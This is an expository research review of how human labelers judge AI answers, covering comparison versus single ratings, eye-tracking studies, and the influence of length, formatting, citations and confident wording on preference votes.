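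Human feedback suggests that comparing AI answers can favor either accuracy or style. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) had people rate single answers from 1 to 7 and, independently, choose between pairs of the same answers. The ratings and choices disagreed in 58% of comparisons. Most disagreements involved a tie under one method, and the two methods favored opposite answers in only about 14% of comparisons. In one case, people comparing the answers chose the denser one and found the other dull, while people rating them singly penalized the density. In others, dense answers got higher ratings, but people preferred accuracy when comparing. Chosen and rejected answers had no discernible difference in average length, so comparison did not generally favor longer answers in this study, though a 128-token cap ruled out very long ones.

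Comparing answers seems to have increased the influence of both quality and length in *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). A model answered 30 legal tasks at three intended levels of quality, and 51 lawyers judged the answers. Lawyers comparing two answers preferred the one intended to be better 66.9% of the time. When they scored answers singly against a list of criteria, the one intended to be better came out ahead only 54.2% of the time. The better answers also tended to be longer, so the researchers regenerated some of the weaker answers to make them the longer ones, and returning lawyers judged 300 of these pairs. The researchers estimated that length was associated with about 66% of the lawyers' original preference above chance. Some of that may be legitimate, because careful legal work often takes more words.

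### Differences of degree

*Distinction Bias* (Hsee and Zhang, 2004) argues that joint evaluation exaggerates differences of degree more than differences of kind. In one study, 249 students imagined having written a book of poems that had sold 0, 80, 160 or 240 copies, and predicted their happiness on a scale from 1 to 9. Predictions from students who saw all four cases averaged 3.34 for 80 copies and 8.54 for 240, compared with 7.14 and 7.86 from students who saw only one case. In both conditions, students predicted that selling nothing would feel bad. When the researchers replaced sales with grades from A to D, which students know how to judge without a comparison, the two conditions gave nearly the same results.

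In another experiment, students chose between recalling a failure while eating a 15-gram chocolate and recalling a success while eating a 5-gram one. Sixty-five percent chose the failure and the larger chocolate. A separate group of students each got one option without knowing about the alternative, and those who recalled a success were about three points happier on a nine-point scale.

The evidence for this bias is mixed. *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes* (Anvari, Olsen and colleagues, 2021) repeated two of the original experiments with 824 people. The poem-book result held, but an experiment with lists of positive and negative words did not consistently show the effect.

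If the bias carries over to AI answers, it should affect length more than correctness. An extra 200 words is a difference of degree, and a labeler comparing answers could give it far more weight than a user who reads only one. A right date and a wrong date differ in kind, so comparison should exaggerate that difference less, provided the labeler knows which date is right. So comparison isn't always the better guide, even though it gives people more information. *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A* (Conversable Economist, 2018) reports that the legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes this argument about preference reversals in general.

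### Three answers that beat each other in a circle

If the weights change from pair to pair, a person's choices may not fit any single ranking. Bower and Balzano (2020), in *Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features*, build this into a version of the Bradley-Terry model. Each item has a list of features, and fixed weights say how much each feature matters. But when people compare items $i$ and $j$, they use only the $t$ features on which those two items differ most:

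$$P(i \text{ preferred to } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\sum_{k \in \tau(i,j)} w_k (U_{ik} - U_{jk})}}$$

Here $U_{ik}$ is item $i$'s value on feature $k$, $w_k$ is the weight of that feature, and $\tau(i,j)$ is the set of features that stand out in the pair. If the set always contains every feature, the formula reduces to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, with each item's score equal to the weighted sum of its feature values.

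In this invented example, labelers compare three answers in pairs and judge each pair only on the feature that differs most. Accuracy has a weight of 0.4, and detail and clarity each have a weight of 0.3.

| | Accuracy | Detail | Clarity | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer X | 8 | 6 | 5 | 6.5 |
| Answer Y | 5 | 8 | 6 | 6.2 |
| Answer Z | 6 | 5 | 8 | 6.3 |

X and Y differ most in accuracy, where X leads by 3, so X wins 77% of the time. Y and Z differ most in detail, and Y wins 71% of the time. Z and X differ most in clarity, and Z wins 71% of the time. A single score per answer cannot put X above Y, Y above Z, and Z above X, so a reward model's scores can only be a compromise. If the labelers in this example considered every feature, they would rank the answers consistently, with X first, Z second, and Y last.

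Real comparisons have shown milder inconsistencies of this kind. Bower and Balzano reanalyzed judgments of how compact US legislative districts look. People always chose district A over B, and they chose B over C 67% of the time. Under the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, A should beat C at least as reliably as it beats B, but A beat C only 70% of the time. A's outline differs obviously from those of B and C in how irregular it is, while B and C look alike in many ways.

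In the data, 48 sets of three districts suited this test. In 17 of them, the first district beat the third less often than the Bradley-Terry model allows, but none formed a full cycle. Each pair had only about 55 judgments on average, so chance could explain some of the 17. Firmer support comes from separate data in which people ranked several districts at once. The salient-feature model, trained only on pairs, predicted these rankings better than the ordinary model in six of seven datasets. On comparisons of shoes, it did about as well as the ordinary model.

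### What could an experiment check?

The ratio prediction separates the theories most clearly. An experimenter could add the same neutral passage to both answers, which keeps the difference in length the same but brings the ratio closer to one, and see whether the preference for the longer answer weakens. Bordalo and colleagues' model predicts that it will. Range theories predict no change, and so does Bower and Balzano's model if its length feature is a plain word count. If the feature is the logarithm of the word count, Bower and Balzano's model also responds to ratios, so the experimenter would have to choose the scale in advance.

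Reversals should be more common when the two answers are close in quality. In the worked example with details of 4 and 6, A led by 0.1 on reflection. If A's accuracy were 10 instead of 9, it would lead by 0.8, and B would win only if δ were below 3/7, or about 0.43. The brightness experiments with snacks showed the same pattern, and Bansal and colleagues found that ratings and choices disagreed more when people saw the two answers as close in quality. The second finding is weaker support because ordinary random error also changes more choices when the options are close. A convincing test would show that choices between close options shift toward the salient answer, not just toward 50%.

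Haste should also strengthen the effect, since salient attributes draw attention automatically and correcting for that probably takes time. Bordalo and colleagues' formula does not include time, so this prediction also assumes that δ falls when people hurry. In a study by Yang and colleagues, lawyers took a median of 1.9 minutes to compare a pair of answers and 4.7 minutes to score one answer by the criteria. The researchers suggest that shortcuts such as favoring the longer answer may explain part of the difference. Giving labelers the same pairs with different time limits would test the prediction directly.

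The choice between the same two answers should also depend on the display. If labelers give weight to length because the two lengths contrast, the longer answer should lose some of its advantage when they rate each answer alone on a separate screen. Telling labelers the usual range of lengths for a question should also reduce the gap between separate and joint judgments, as the range of distortion ratings did for the CD players. A labeler who values length for its own sake, and already knows how long a good answer should be, would favor the longer answer under every display.

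## What do labelers read when they compare two answers?

Labelers often choose between two answers without reading both to the end. Eye-tracking and mouse-tracking studies have found that readers pay more attention to the beginning of an answer than to the rest, and tend to return to the answer they choose. These studies do not show whether attention changes the choice, because people also look longer at what they already prefer.

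### Where readers stop

In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) recorded how 300 people read 1,000 response pairs, with three people judging each pair. The resulting dataset, PreferRead, uses pairs from Anthropic's public data on helpfulness. The software blurred all the text, so participants had to move the mouse over an answer to reveal a small part at a time. It logged which words the mouse was on and for how long.

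Participants rarely skipped words at the start of an answer but skipped more as it went on. The answers averaged about 136 words, and participants skipped an average of 21.7 words in the answer they rejected and 15.6 in the one they chose. De Langis and colleagues suspect that people often recognize the worse answer early and stop reading it carefully. But some people may have rejected an answer because they missed something good near its end, which would produce the same pattern.

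An error near the end of an answer is easier to miss than one at the top. In the invented example about the 2006 president, the wrong date was in the last bullet. But a labeler can see that an answer is long without reading it, even when the text is blurred, and so could prefer the longer answer without having read the extra text.

People who agreed with each other had read about as much as people who disagreed. Those who agreed had rested the mouse for at least 160 milliseconds on 58% of the words, compared with 57% for those who disagreed. Readers normally spend less time than that on words like "the". Skimming could still be harmful, since three people who all stop before the same mistake may well agree. Agreement was low overall, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.25, where 0 is agreement at chance level and 1 is perfect agreement.

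In 54% of trials, participants went back to text they had left. They re-read the chosen answer in 38.4% of trials, the rejected answer in 25.4% and the prompt in 26.1%. Of those who re-read anything, 74% returned to the chosen answer last. Re-reading was more common among people who agreed with each other, but switching between the two answers was more common among people who disagreed. A single return may often be a check on a decision, while repeated switching suggests that the person found it hard to decide.

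The software randomly chose which answer went on which side, and participants showed no bias toward either side (p = 0.59). With about 3,000 choices, a bias of more than three percentage points would probably have been visible.

In one example of attention to something surprising, a participant compared two answers to a prompt asking for interesting flavorings to mix into beef patties. One answer suggested a teriyaki marinade or a Cajun mix, while the other digressed to the use of mayonnaise as a weapon. The participant lingered on the remark about weapons and chose the answer that contained it. A single case can't show that the surprise caused the choice, and the participant may have lingered only to work out what the remark meant.

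The blurring makes reading slower and less natural, and it may also strengthen the link between looking and choosing. Caltech's *peripheral visual information affects choice* reports that people tended to choose the snack they had looked at longer, and that this tendency was twice as strong when the screen hid the snack they weren't looking at. PreferRead hides almost everything except the words under the mouse, so its results may overstate how closely attention and choice are linked on an ordinary labeling screen.

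### Different words on the left and the right

In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) left the text visible and tracked people's mouse movements and, through their webcams, their eyes. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk picked a topic they wanted to learn about and asked language models their own questions. The dataset, IFLLM, contains 1,336 of these exchanges. In 695 of them, the worker compared two models' answers side by side.

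The paper's abstract lists 59 workers, and a later section lists 83, because the researchers removed 24 after checking the quality of their work. Removing those workers also removed 9.4% of the tasks, but the paper gives the same total of 1,336 exchanges for both groups, so it is unclear whether the total includes the discarded work. 27 workers completed 80% of the tasks, so the results depend heavily on the reading habits of a small group.

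Workers paid most attention to the early part of an answer, but exactly where they looked depended on which side the answer was on. For medium-length answers, they concentrated on the opening words of the right answer, and on the end of the first line and the beginning of the next few lines of the left answer. They also read the left answer faster. When answers were short, workers reached the end quickly and reread the text, but with longer answers they spent more time near the top.

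People varied widely around these averages. Some read steadily to the end, some read partway and then went back, and some barely read the answer.

The same sentence might therefore get more attention on one side of the screen than on the other. The measurements are rough, though. De Langis and colleagues used a mouse instead of webcams because webcam tracking is often too imprecise to capture the small eye movements of reading. If the error varied across the screen, it could account for part of the left-right difference. Chang and colleagues didn't test whether the difference in attention affected which answer people chose.

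The researchers tested whether attention data helped predict which answer a worker chose. One of their models was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. It used the lengths of the question and answers, along with measurements of where the worker looked and moved the mouse.

| Information used to predict the choice | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Text only, trained language models | 55–56% |
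| Text and selected attention features, language model | 59% |
| All features, random forest | 61% |
| Selected features without mouse data, random forest | 61% |
| Selected features without gaze data, random forest | 63% |
| Selected features, random forest | 64% |

The 64% figure is probably too high. The researchers picked the 50 most useful features using all the data, including the pairs they later tested the model on. Without this selection, accuracy was 61%. The comparison between 55% and 64% also involves two different kinds of model. When the researchers gave the selected attention features to the same language model that had read the text, its accuracy rose from 55% to 59%.

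Predictions from text alone were only slightly better than guessing. This was partly because the researchers had picked widely used models that seldom made obvious errors on these topics, so the choices were often close.

Measures of how long and how far a worker had read were among the most useful features, and they mattered more than the length of the answers. Workers were more likely to prefer an answer if they had read further into it, but they may have kept reading because they liked it. Some of the features also included time when the worker was already recording a preference or typing the next question. The mouse data is also harder to interpret because workers had to move the mouse into a long answer to scroll through it.

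### Longer looks at answers other people rejected

In a laboratory study, people spent more time per word on the rejected answers and looked at those words more often, but the differences were small, at about a fifth of a standard deviation. Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *OASST-ETC Dataset*, used an eye tracker to record 24 people, after excluding two others because of poor data. Each person judged pairs of answers to 30 of the 360 prompts. They saw the two answers one after the other, rated each and then chose between them.

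In this study, "rejected" refers to the rankings volunteers gave when they built the original dataset. The participants' own choices matched those rankings only 58% of the time. The study therefore shows that people read an answer more slowly when others had ranked it lower, whatever they themselves thought of it.

Some of the difference in reading time probably comes from the text itself. The researchers also used a model that predicts eye movements from text, trained on recordings of ordinary reading. Without any information about the comparison, it still predicted more reading time for the rejected answers, though the difference was smaller than in the human data. Clumsy or confusing writing can slow readers down, so longer reading time isn't always a sign of interest.

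Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues (2026), in *Gaze Patterns Predict Preference and Confidence in Pairwise AI Image Evaluation*, studied images instead of text. Thirty people each compared 60 pairs of AI-generated images, shown side by side with the prompt. They divided their attention about evenly between the two images until the last second before their decision. Their eyes then moved toward the one they were about to choose, and when they pressed the key, they were looking at it about 80% of the time.

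The image that people looked at first did not predict their choice, but the one they looked at last predicted it with 76% accuracy. Without the last look, the other gaze measurements still predicted the choice with 68% accuracy. People spent an average of 2.30 seconds per trial looking at the chosen image and 2.13 looking at the other. They switched between images 0.38 times per second when they were unsure and 0.31 times when they were confident. This fits with the PreferRead finding that people who went back and forth between answers were more likely to disagree.

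### Do people look because they have already chosen?

In *Behavioral signatures of post-decisional attention in preferential choice*, Zylberberg, Krajbich and Shadlen (2026) built a model in which people look at an option because they have already decided on it, and looking does not influence the decision. They compared it with data from several snack experiments, including the one behind the attentional drift-diffusion model, which assumes that people discount whichever option they aren't looking at.

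The new model explained why people usually look last at what they choose and why their eyes move toward it shortly before they respond. In the data, people became even more likely to look at the chosen snack just after pressing the key, when looking could no longer affect the choice.

The researchers also examined choices that went against people's own ratings. If looking at a snack raises its chance of being chosen, people who choose the snack they rated lower should usually have looked at it for an especially long time. But the difference in looking time between the chosen and rejected snacks was about the same whether or not the choice matched the ratings.

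But the new model also could not explain why, in trials with two or three separate looks, a longer first look at a snack made people more likely to choose it, even though they had looked elsewhere before deciding. Zylberberg and colleagues conclude that eye movements before a response probably reflect both the decision process and what happens after the decision.

People also look more at the option they pick when asked to choose the one they don't want, according to research cited in *The effect of order of dwells on the first dwell gaze bias*. *Visual attention modulates the integration of goal-relevant evidence and not value* likewise concludes that attention affects how people use evidence relevant to their task, not how they use value itself. A labeler asked to pick the worse answer might therefore spend more time on it.

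The final return to the chosen answer in PreferRead could be a check made after the decision. This could also explain some of the extra reading time in IFLLM, especially the time recorded while workers were entering their preferences.

This also matters for researchers who want to train on attention data. *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling* (2026) proposes giving reward models data on where readers look, because gaze reflects mental effort relevant to their preferences. If attention mainly reveals what people prefer, the data could make the reward model more accurate. But if people also look at a phrase because it is odd or because of where it appears on the screen, the data would also give the reward model information about oddness and position.

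### Experiments that move attention

To show that looking affects choice, researchers have to change where people look. *A Meta-Analysis on the Effect of Visual Attention on Choice* (Bhatnagar and Orquin, 2022) combined experiments that did this with choices between two options. People chose an option 54.1% of the time when experimenters showed it for longer than the other, and 53.2% of the time when experimenters made it the last one they looked at. Making it the first one they looked at had no detectable effect (50.7%).

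These effects are small but could matter if they consistently favored the same feature. If labelers would otherwise split evenly, a 54.1% share corresponds to a score difference of about 0.16 in the Bradley-Terry model.

In *Exploiting the dynamics of gaze to modulate the evaluation of risky prospects*, Le Pelley and Newell (2026) manipulated which option people looked at last before deciding, in two experiments with 217 people. Participants chose between a guaranteed number of points and a 50% chance of winning more. They were asked to decide once an eye tracker had recorded them looking at the target option for at least 750 milliseconds and the other for at least 250. As a result, they looked at the target last in about 88% of trials, although they had not spent more time on it overall.

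After each choice, the software made the chosen option slightly worse and the other slightly better, until the person valued the two about equally. A certain 100 points was worth about as much as a 50% chance of 283 when the target was the certain option, and a 50% chance of 266 when the target was the gamble. Changing which option people looked at last therefore changed the value of the gamble by about 6%.

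None of the four studies of AI answers and images controlled attention in this way, and no published experiment seems to have done so while people compared written AI answers. Experiments that rearrange the display or highlight a passage come closer to controlling attention, because they change what a labeler is likely to notice.

Choices made after an interruption are also harder to interpret for written answers than for simple gambles. Le Pelley and Newell used two numbers and a simple picture of the odds so that people could take in both options before being asked to decide. If an experimenter interrupts someone halfway through a 300-word answer, the person may choose the other one because they never reached the relevant facts, even if attention had no effect on how they weighed what they had read.

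An experiment could avoid this by letting people read both answers in full, checking that they remember the important points, and only then directing their attention. Researchers could adapt PreferRead's blurring software to reveal one randomly chosen answer for a few extra seconds after the first reading, before asking for a decision. If people chose that answer more than half the time, the extra attention would be the cause.

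## Do length, formatting and confident wording change which answer people prefer?

People who compare AI answers tend to vote for the longer one and the one with more formatting, but it is unclear how much of this comes from the length and formatting themselves, because longer, well-organized answers are often better. To separate these effects, researchers have to change one feature, keep the substance the same and see whether people's choices change. The best-known experiments of this kind with human judges used models from 2023, and a more recent one was very small. The clearest result from these experiments is that people miss more factual errors in answers that sound confident.

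### What the preferred answers have in common

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, compared the preferred and rejected answers in 49,865 Chatbot Arena votes. The preferred answers were about 20% longer on average, and more of them contained lists and bold text.

| | Preferred answers | Rejected answers |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 191.6 | 159.8 |
| Contain a list | 38.8% | 31.7% |
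| Contain an exclamation mark | 18.5% | 15.8% |
| Contain bold text | 7.6% | 4.5% |
| Contain a link | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Contain an emoji | 0.7% | 0.6% |

These percentages understate the pattern, because a pair with a list in both answers counts in both columns, whichever answer wins. When only one answer had a list, that answer must have won at least 55% of the time. For bold text, the minimum is about 63%. Links and emojis made little difference, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that people do not share the preference for them that GPT-4 showed as a judge.

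None of this shows that anyone chose an answer because of its formatting. Suppose a strong model puts bold text in every answer, a weak model never does, and the strong model wins 60% of their comparisons because it is more accurate. Answers with bold text then win 60% of the time, even if no voter cares about bold text.

### How style control works

Chatbot Arena's developers tried to deal with this problem by adding style to the calculation behind their rankings. The ordinary ranking uses the Bradley-Terry model, with one strength for each AI model instead of one score for each answer. Style control, which Li and colleagues introduced in 2024, adds a term for each style feature:

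$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_f \gamma_f z_f)}}$$

Here $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the strengths of the two models, and $z_f$ is the difference between their answers on feature $f$, as a share of the two answers' combined total. The developers rescale each difference so that one unit is one standard deviation across pairs. The coefficient $\gamma_f$ is the weight of that feature in the votes.

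The regression can separate a model's strength from its style because the difference in length between two models' answers varies from prompt to prompt. If a model wins more often when its answer is longer, the regression attributes some of its wins to length and lowers its estimated strength.

The original version of the post, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), gives these coefficients:

| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
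|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and formatting | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

If two models are equally strong and one answer is longer by one standard deviation, the longer answer has a 56% chance of winning (coefficient 0.249). An answer with one standard deviation more list items has a 51% chance. The coefficient for lists is more than three times as large when the regression leaves out length, because answers with many list items also tend to be long. The coefficient for length barely changes when formatting is added, so most of the apparent preference for formatting in these votes overlaps with the preference for length.

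Including both kinds of feature in the regression changed some rankings considerably. GPT-4o-mini fell from sixth place to eleventh and Grok-2-mini from sixth to eighteenth, while Claude 3 Opus rose from sixteenth to tenth. These models are now more than two years old, but the method is still in use. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues extended it to emojis and emotional tone. The site, now called Arena, had both an ordinary and a style-controlled ranking in July 2026, and Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) compared their own results with both in *What Wins a Vote?* According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena added similar terms in May 2026 for two other biases it had found in a new set of votes, one toward the model on the left and one toward models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation.

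Style control adjusts for the features but cannot show why they are correlated with winning. Li and colleagues give the example of a reasoning question, where a step-by-step explanation makes an answer both longer and better. The regression would then count some of the benefit of good reasoning as a preference for length. The researchers planned randomized trials to address this.

Style control also misses some effects of salience. Its equation includes only differences between the two answers, so when both contain the same amount of bold text, it cannot detect any effect of the bolding, such as a change in which sentences people read.

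### Bold text in French votes

Zilinskas and colleagues applied a similar method to Compar:IA, a voting site run by the French government. They analyzed 137,293 votes on answers from models including several released in 2026, and used only the text on the screen when the person voted. For each feature, the table gives the increase in an answer's odds of winning when it leads by one standard deviation, after adjusting for which models wrote the answers.

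| | Feature by itself | With other formatting | With length and language too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 27.0% | 19.0% | 11.0% |
| Headers | 22.3% | 9.1% | 6.8% |
| Lists | 16.8% | 6.6% | 1.7% |
| Emojis | 8.8% | 3.5% | 3.3% |
| Code blocks | 4.8% | 0.8% | 2.4% |

The last estimate for lists and the middle one for code blocks are too small to distinguish from zero. If two answers would otherwise be equally likely to win, an 11% increase in the odds means the one with more bold text wins 52.6% of the time.

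Greater length was associated with 8.3% higher odds of an answer being preferred in the full regression, slightly less than bold. Length mattered far more in Chatbot Arena. The results differ partly because Zilinskas and colleagues also included measures of vocabulary and sentence structure, some of which depend heavily on length. Before they added these, length had the largest coefficient in the French data as well. The two studies' coefficients can't be compared directly, though, because the French study uses plain differences and Li and colleagues use relative ones.

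The largest stable association was with vocabulary variety, measured as the number of different words an answer used within each stretch of 50 words. A one-standard-deviation lead on this measure went with 16.8% higher odds of winning. The measure was almost unrelated to total length, and it may partly reflect technical terms or other vocabulary specific to the topic. Salience is not an obvious explanation, because a reader has to read the text to notice how varied its vocabulary is.

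Bold text was less strongly linked to people's votes in longer conversations, while the link with varied vocabulary changed little. In the full regression, a lead in bold text went with 15.8% higher odds of winning when people voted after one exchange, but only 3.1% when they voted after several. For varied vocabulary, the figures were 16.2% and 13.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. This fits the idea that bold text influences people by standing out visually, since they see it immediately and a longer conversation gives them more to judge by. But users chose whether to continue, and those who did may have asked different questions or received different answers.

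Other results suggest that formatting is useful, not just eye-catching. Code blocks were associated with higher odds of winning for coding requests (13.1%) and lower odds for writing tasks (−6.1%), as we would expect if people reward formatting that suits the task. Bold text was associated with winning for advice, explanations and summaries, but not for translations, where there is little reason to emphasize anything. The task categories came from simple, unvalidated keyword rules, so these results are only suggestive.

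Much of the raw association also came from which models use bold text. Without controlling for the models, a lead in bold text went with 29.1% higher odds, compared with 11.0% in the full regression. Some of that difference could arise because models that format heavily also happen to give better answers, as in the example of the strong and the weak model.

In the French data, correcting the ranking for formatting did not bring it closer to the models' performance on other tests, as it might have if formatting misled voters. Across 38 models, the ranking's correlation with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, was 0.717 before the correction and 0.703 after. The corrected ranking had a lower correlation with all seven measures the researchers used, though no single difference was clearly distinguishable from zero. This gives some reason to doubt that the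 association between formatting and votes is all bias. It cannot show that voters are right to favor formatting, because benchmarks do not measure everything people want from an answer.

Correcting for style changes some models' ranks substantially. On Compar:IA's live site, which applies the correction by default, it moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium 2508 from second to 28th. The benchmark comparison did not cover the models whose ranks changed most.

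### When does length stop helping?

The French votes fit salience theory's prediction that length matters most when answers are short. Among shorter answers, a one-standard-deviation lead in length went with 44.6% higher odds of winning, compared with 6.3% among longer ones. However, short answers are also more likely to have left something out, so extra words are more useful in them.

Votes on AI models that search the web suggest that people consider what the question needs. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 12,652 votes from a section of Chatbot Arena for such models. Between two equally strong models, an answer longer by one standard deviation had a 58% chance of winning overall, but only 54% when the prompt asked for a fact (length coefficients of 0.334 and 0.156). Answers to factual prompts averaged 168 words, against 393 for prompts that asked for analysis.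 Contrast alone does not explain why length would matter less when answers are short. A more natural explanation is that someone who wants a date or a name has little use for a longer answer.

Length made very little difference in Anthropic's public dataset of comparisons on helpfulness and harmlessness. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, found that the chosen answers were on average about three words, or 16 characters, longer than the rejected ones. In most pairs, the two answers were nearly the same length, so the difference was rarely noticeable.

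Results from scientists are mixed. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analyzed two sets of comparisons between answers to scientific questions. In SciArena, with 12,249 comparisons by 102 researchers, greater length had no detectable association with winning (−1.2 percentage points per standard deviation). In ResearchQA, with 169 comparisons by 31 judges who had PhDs or were studying for them, greater length was associated with a 21.4-point higher chance of winning.

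The second figure is hard to interpret. The ResearchQA answers all came from two models, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the regression did not control for which model wrote each answer. If one model usually wrote longer answers and the judges preferred it for some other reason, the regression would attribute that preference to length. SciArena's result is better evidence because it included 23 models and its regression accounted for differences between them. It suggests that a preference for longer answers is not universal, at least among experts who judge answers in their own field.

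Together, these datasets are hard to reconcile with a fixed bonus for every extra word. Contrast and usefulness both imply that the value of length depends on the pair of answers being compared. The votes alone can't distinguish these two explanations, because the answer that looks longer on the screen usually also covers more of the question.

### Citations that do not support the claim

Citations may make an answer look reliable even if the cited pages are about something else, because readers notice citations easily but need time to check them. In the Search Arena votes, a one-standard-deviation lead in the number of citations corresponded to a 55% chance of winning against an equally strong model (coefficient 0.209).

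Miroyan and colleagues then examined whether the citations supported the claims beside them. For about 800 conversations, they retrieved the cited pages and used a language model to split each answer into claims and label each citation as supporting, irrelevant or contradicting. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27, so people seemed to reward both about equally. Contradicting citations had no detectable effect.

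This is the strongest case in the vote data that preferences follow appearance rather than quality, because an irrelevant citation does little to support the claim. But it is still a correlation, and answers with many irrelevant citations may also draw on more sources or cover more ground. Some of the citations labeled irrelevant were on a related topic or supported a slightly different claim, so a user who followed the link could still have found it useful.

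Users also seemed to care which sites an answer cited. Answers did slightly better when they cited community blogs, social media or technical sites such as Stack Overflow, and slightly worse when they cited Wikipedia. After looking at rejected answers that cited Wikipedia, the researchers suggest that its articles were often too broad for the question or, as with sports news, not recent enough. If so, users were judging whether the source suited the question as well as noticing that the answer cited one.

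Researchers comparing scientific answers appear to have been more critical. They could look at the cited sources. Hou and colleagues measured how many citations each answer contained and how evenly these were spread across sources. The numbers below are the percentage-point changes in an answer's chance of winning when it leads the other answer by one standard deviation on a given measure.

| | SciArena | ResearchQA |
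|---|---|---|
| More varied sources | +1.8 | +11.7 |
| More citations in total | −3.5 | −6.5 |
| More mismatches between the text and the reference list | – | −10.1 |

The negative effect of more citations and the positive effect in Search Arena come from regressions that measure different things. Hou and colleagues controlled for the variety of sources, so their estimate compares answers with equally varied sources but different numbers of citations, where extra citations often mean citing the same papers repeatedly. Miroyan and colleagues' estimate includes the benefit of citing additional sources. Both results are consistent with people liking a wider range of sources and scientists also finding repeated citations tiresome.

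The penalty for mismatches is more informative. If a citation number has no entry in the reference list, a careful reader can notice without opening any papers, and the judges in ResearchQA appear to have done so. Checking whether a cited paper supports the claim takes longer, and neither of Hou and colleagues' datasets measures how well the judges did that.

### Confident wording and missed errors

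In *Human Feedback is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) varied how confident answers sounded by giving models hidden instructions to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or in a "cautious, defensive and uncertain way". Other instructions asked for complex or simple language. The models summarized news articles, wrote product descriptions and explained how to do things.

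Three separate groups of online workers judged the 1,500 answers. One group rated overall quality from 1 to 5, another marked errors, and the third rated how assertive and complex the answers were. None of them saw the hidden instructions. The assertiveness ratings confirmed that the instructions had worked.

The instructions could also change how many errors the models made, so the researchers checked 300 answers themselves for each type of error. The workers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and missed the most in assertive answers. The workers reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in answers written without special instructions, while the researchers found fewer. The cautious answers were often shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong.

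This is better evidence of a distortion than the vote statistics, because it compares people's judgments with an independent count of errors. Preferring confident wording could be a matter of taste, but marking a false claim as correct is a mistake. However, the researchers knew the study's purpose, and they describe their ratings as a useful estimate, not a strictly unbiased one.

The experiment changed more than how confident the answers sounded, because the models wrote new answers under each instruction. The cautious instruction raised the share of answers that refused the task from 3.5% to 24%. Hosking and colleagues left refusals out of the main comparison, but the remaining answers could still differ in content and length. A cleaner test would take a finished answer and change only phrases such as "it is certain that" and "it may be that".

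Quality ratings also correlated with assertiveness (0.68) and complexity (0.53). These correlations are weaker evidence than the missed errors, because readers may find an answer more assertive when it is good.

The study also suggests that an overall impression can affect judgments of accuracy. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed workers an answer that a model had written for a different prompt. The workers correctly marked it as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in it, even though neither depends on the prompt and the instructions told them to judge facts in absolute terms. Once people think an answer is bad, they may expect to find mistakes in it. Confident wording could similarly create a good impression that leads people to expect fewer mistakes.

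The researchers compared one group's quality ratings with another group's error reports for 900 answers. Refusing the task lowered the ratings most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the source text lowered them much less. A refusal is obvious from the first line, while a factual error takes effort to find, and the workers agreed more about refusals than about factual errors. This pattern fits a salience effect, although people may also have felt that an answer with one mistake was still more useful than no answer.

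Confident wording is hard to classify as either contrast or appearance. It has no visual form like bold text, and although the workers saw two answers at a time, they rated each on its own scale. Hosking and colleagues compare it with research on speech, in which people judge a speaker's intelligence and trustworthiness by style and tone. The labeler uses the tone as evidence that the content is true. A hedge such as "I'm not certain" may also draw attention to a sentence and lead people to check it more carefully, which would be closer to salience, but the study did not measure what people looked at.

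The five models in this experiment included Llama 2 13B and Falcon 40B, which are far weaker than current models, so their error rates are weak evidence about the accuracy of answers today. There is less reason to think that people's trust in a confident tone has changed since 2023, and that trust could do more harm when errors are rarer and harder to spot.

### Short answers, flawed answers and plain text

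In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji deliberately put faults into answers and asked crowd workers, experts and language models to compare them. They prompted GPT-4 to write a correct answer of about 100 words and another of the same length with one minor factual error, such as a made-up name or a wrong number (the prompts are in the 2023 preprint). Other answers were too short or had grammatical mistakes.

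According to Zhang and colleagues' summary, judges sometimes rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too brief or ungrammatical. Anyone can see that an answer is short or badly written, but only someone who knows the right number can spot a wrong one. The result agrees with Hosking and colleagues' finding that factual errors carried little weight.

This doesn't prove a bias toward length, though. A very short answer may leave out something the reader needs, and a long answer with a minor error could reasonably be more useful. A test of length alone would need a longer answer that adds only padding. Yang and colleagues came closer in their test with lawyers, where some of the weaker answers were longer.

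There is less evidence on formatting. Li and colleagues cite earlier research, including *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* by Chen and coauthors (2024), as suggesting that people may favor "pretty" and detailed answers. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared people with AI judges on 30 pairs of answers. One answer in each pair used markdown formatting, such as headings, bullets and bold text, and the other was plain prose. Two people each judged all the pairs, with the formatting displayed as a user would see it and the order shuffled separately for each person.

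Two people preferred the markdown answer in about 34 of 60 judgments (57%). One chose it in 14 of 30 pairs, about what random guessing would produce, so the other must have chosen it in about 20. Four of the five AI judges chose markdown 17 to 40 percentage points more often than the two people did on the same pairs.

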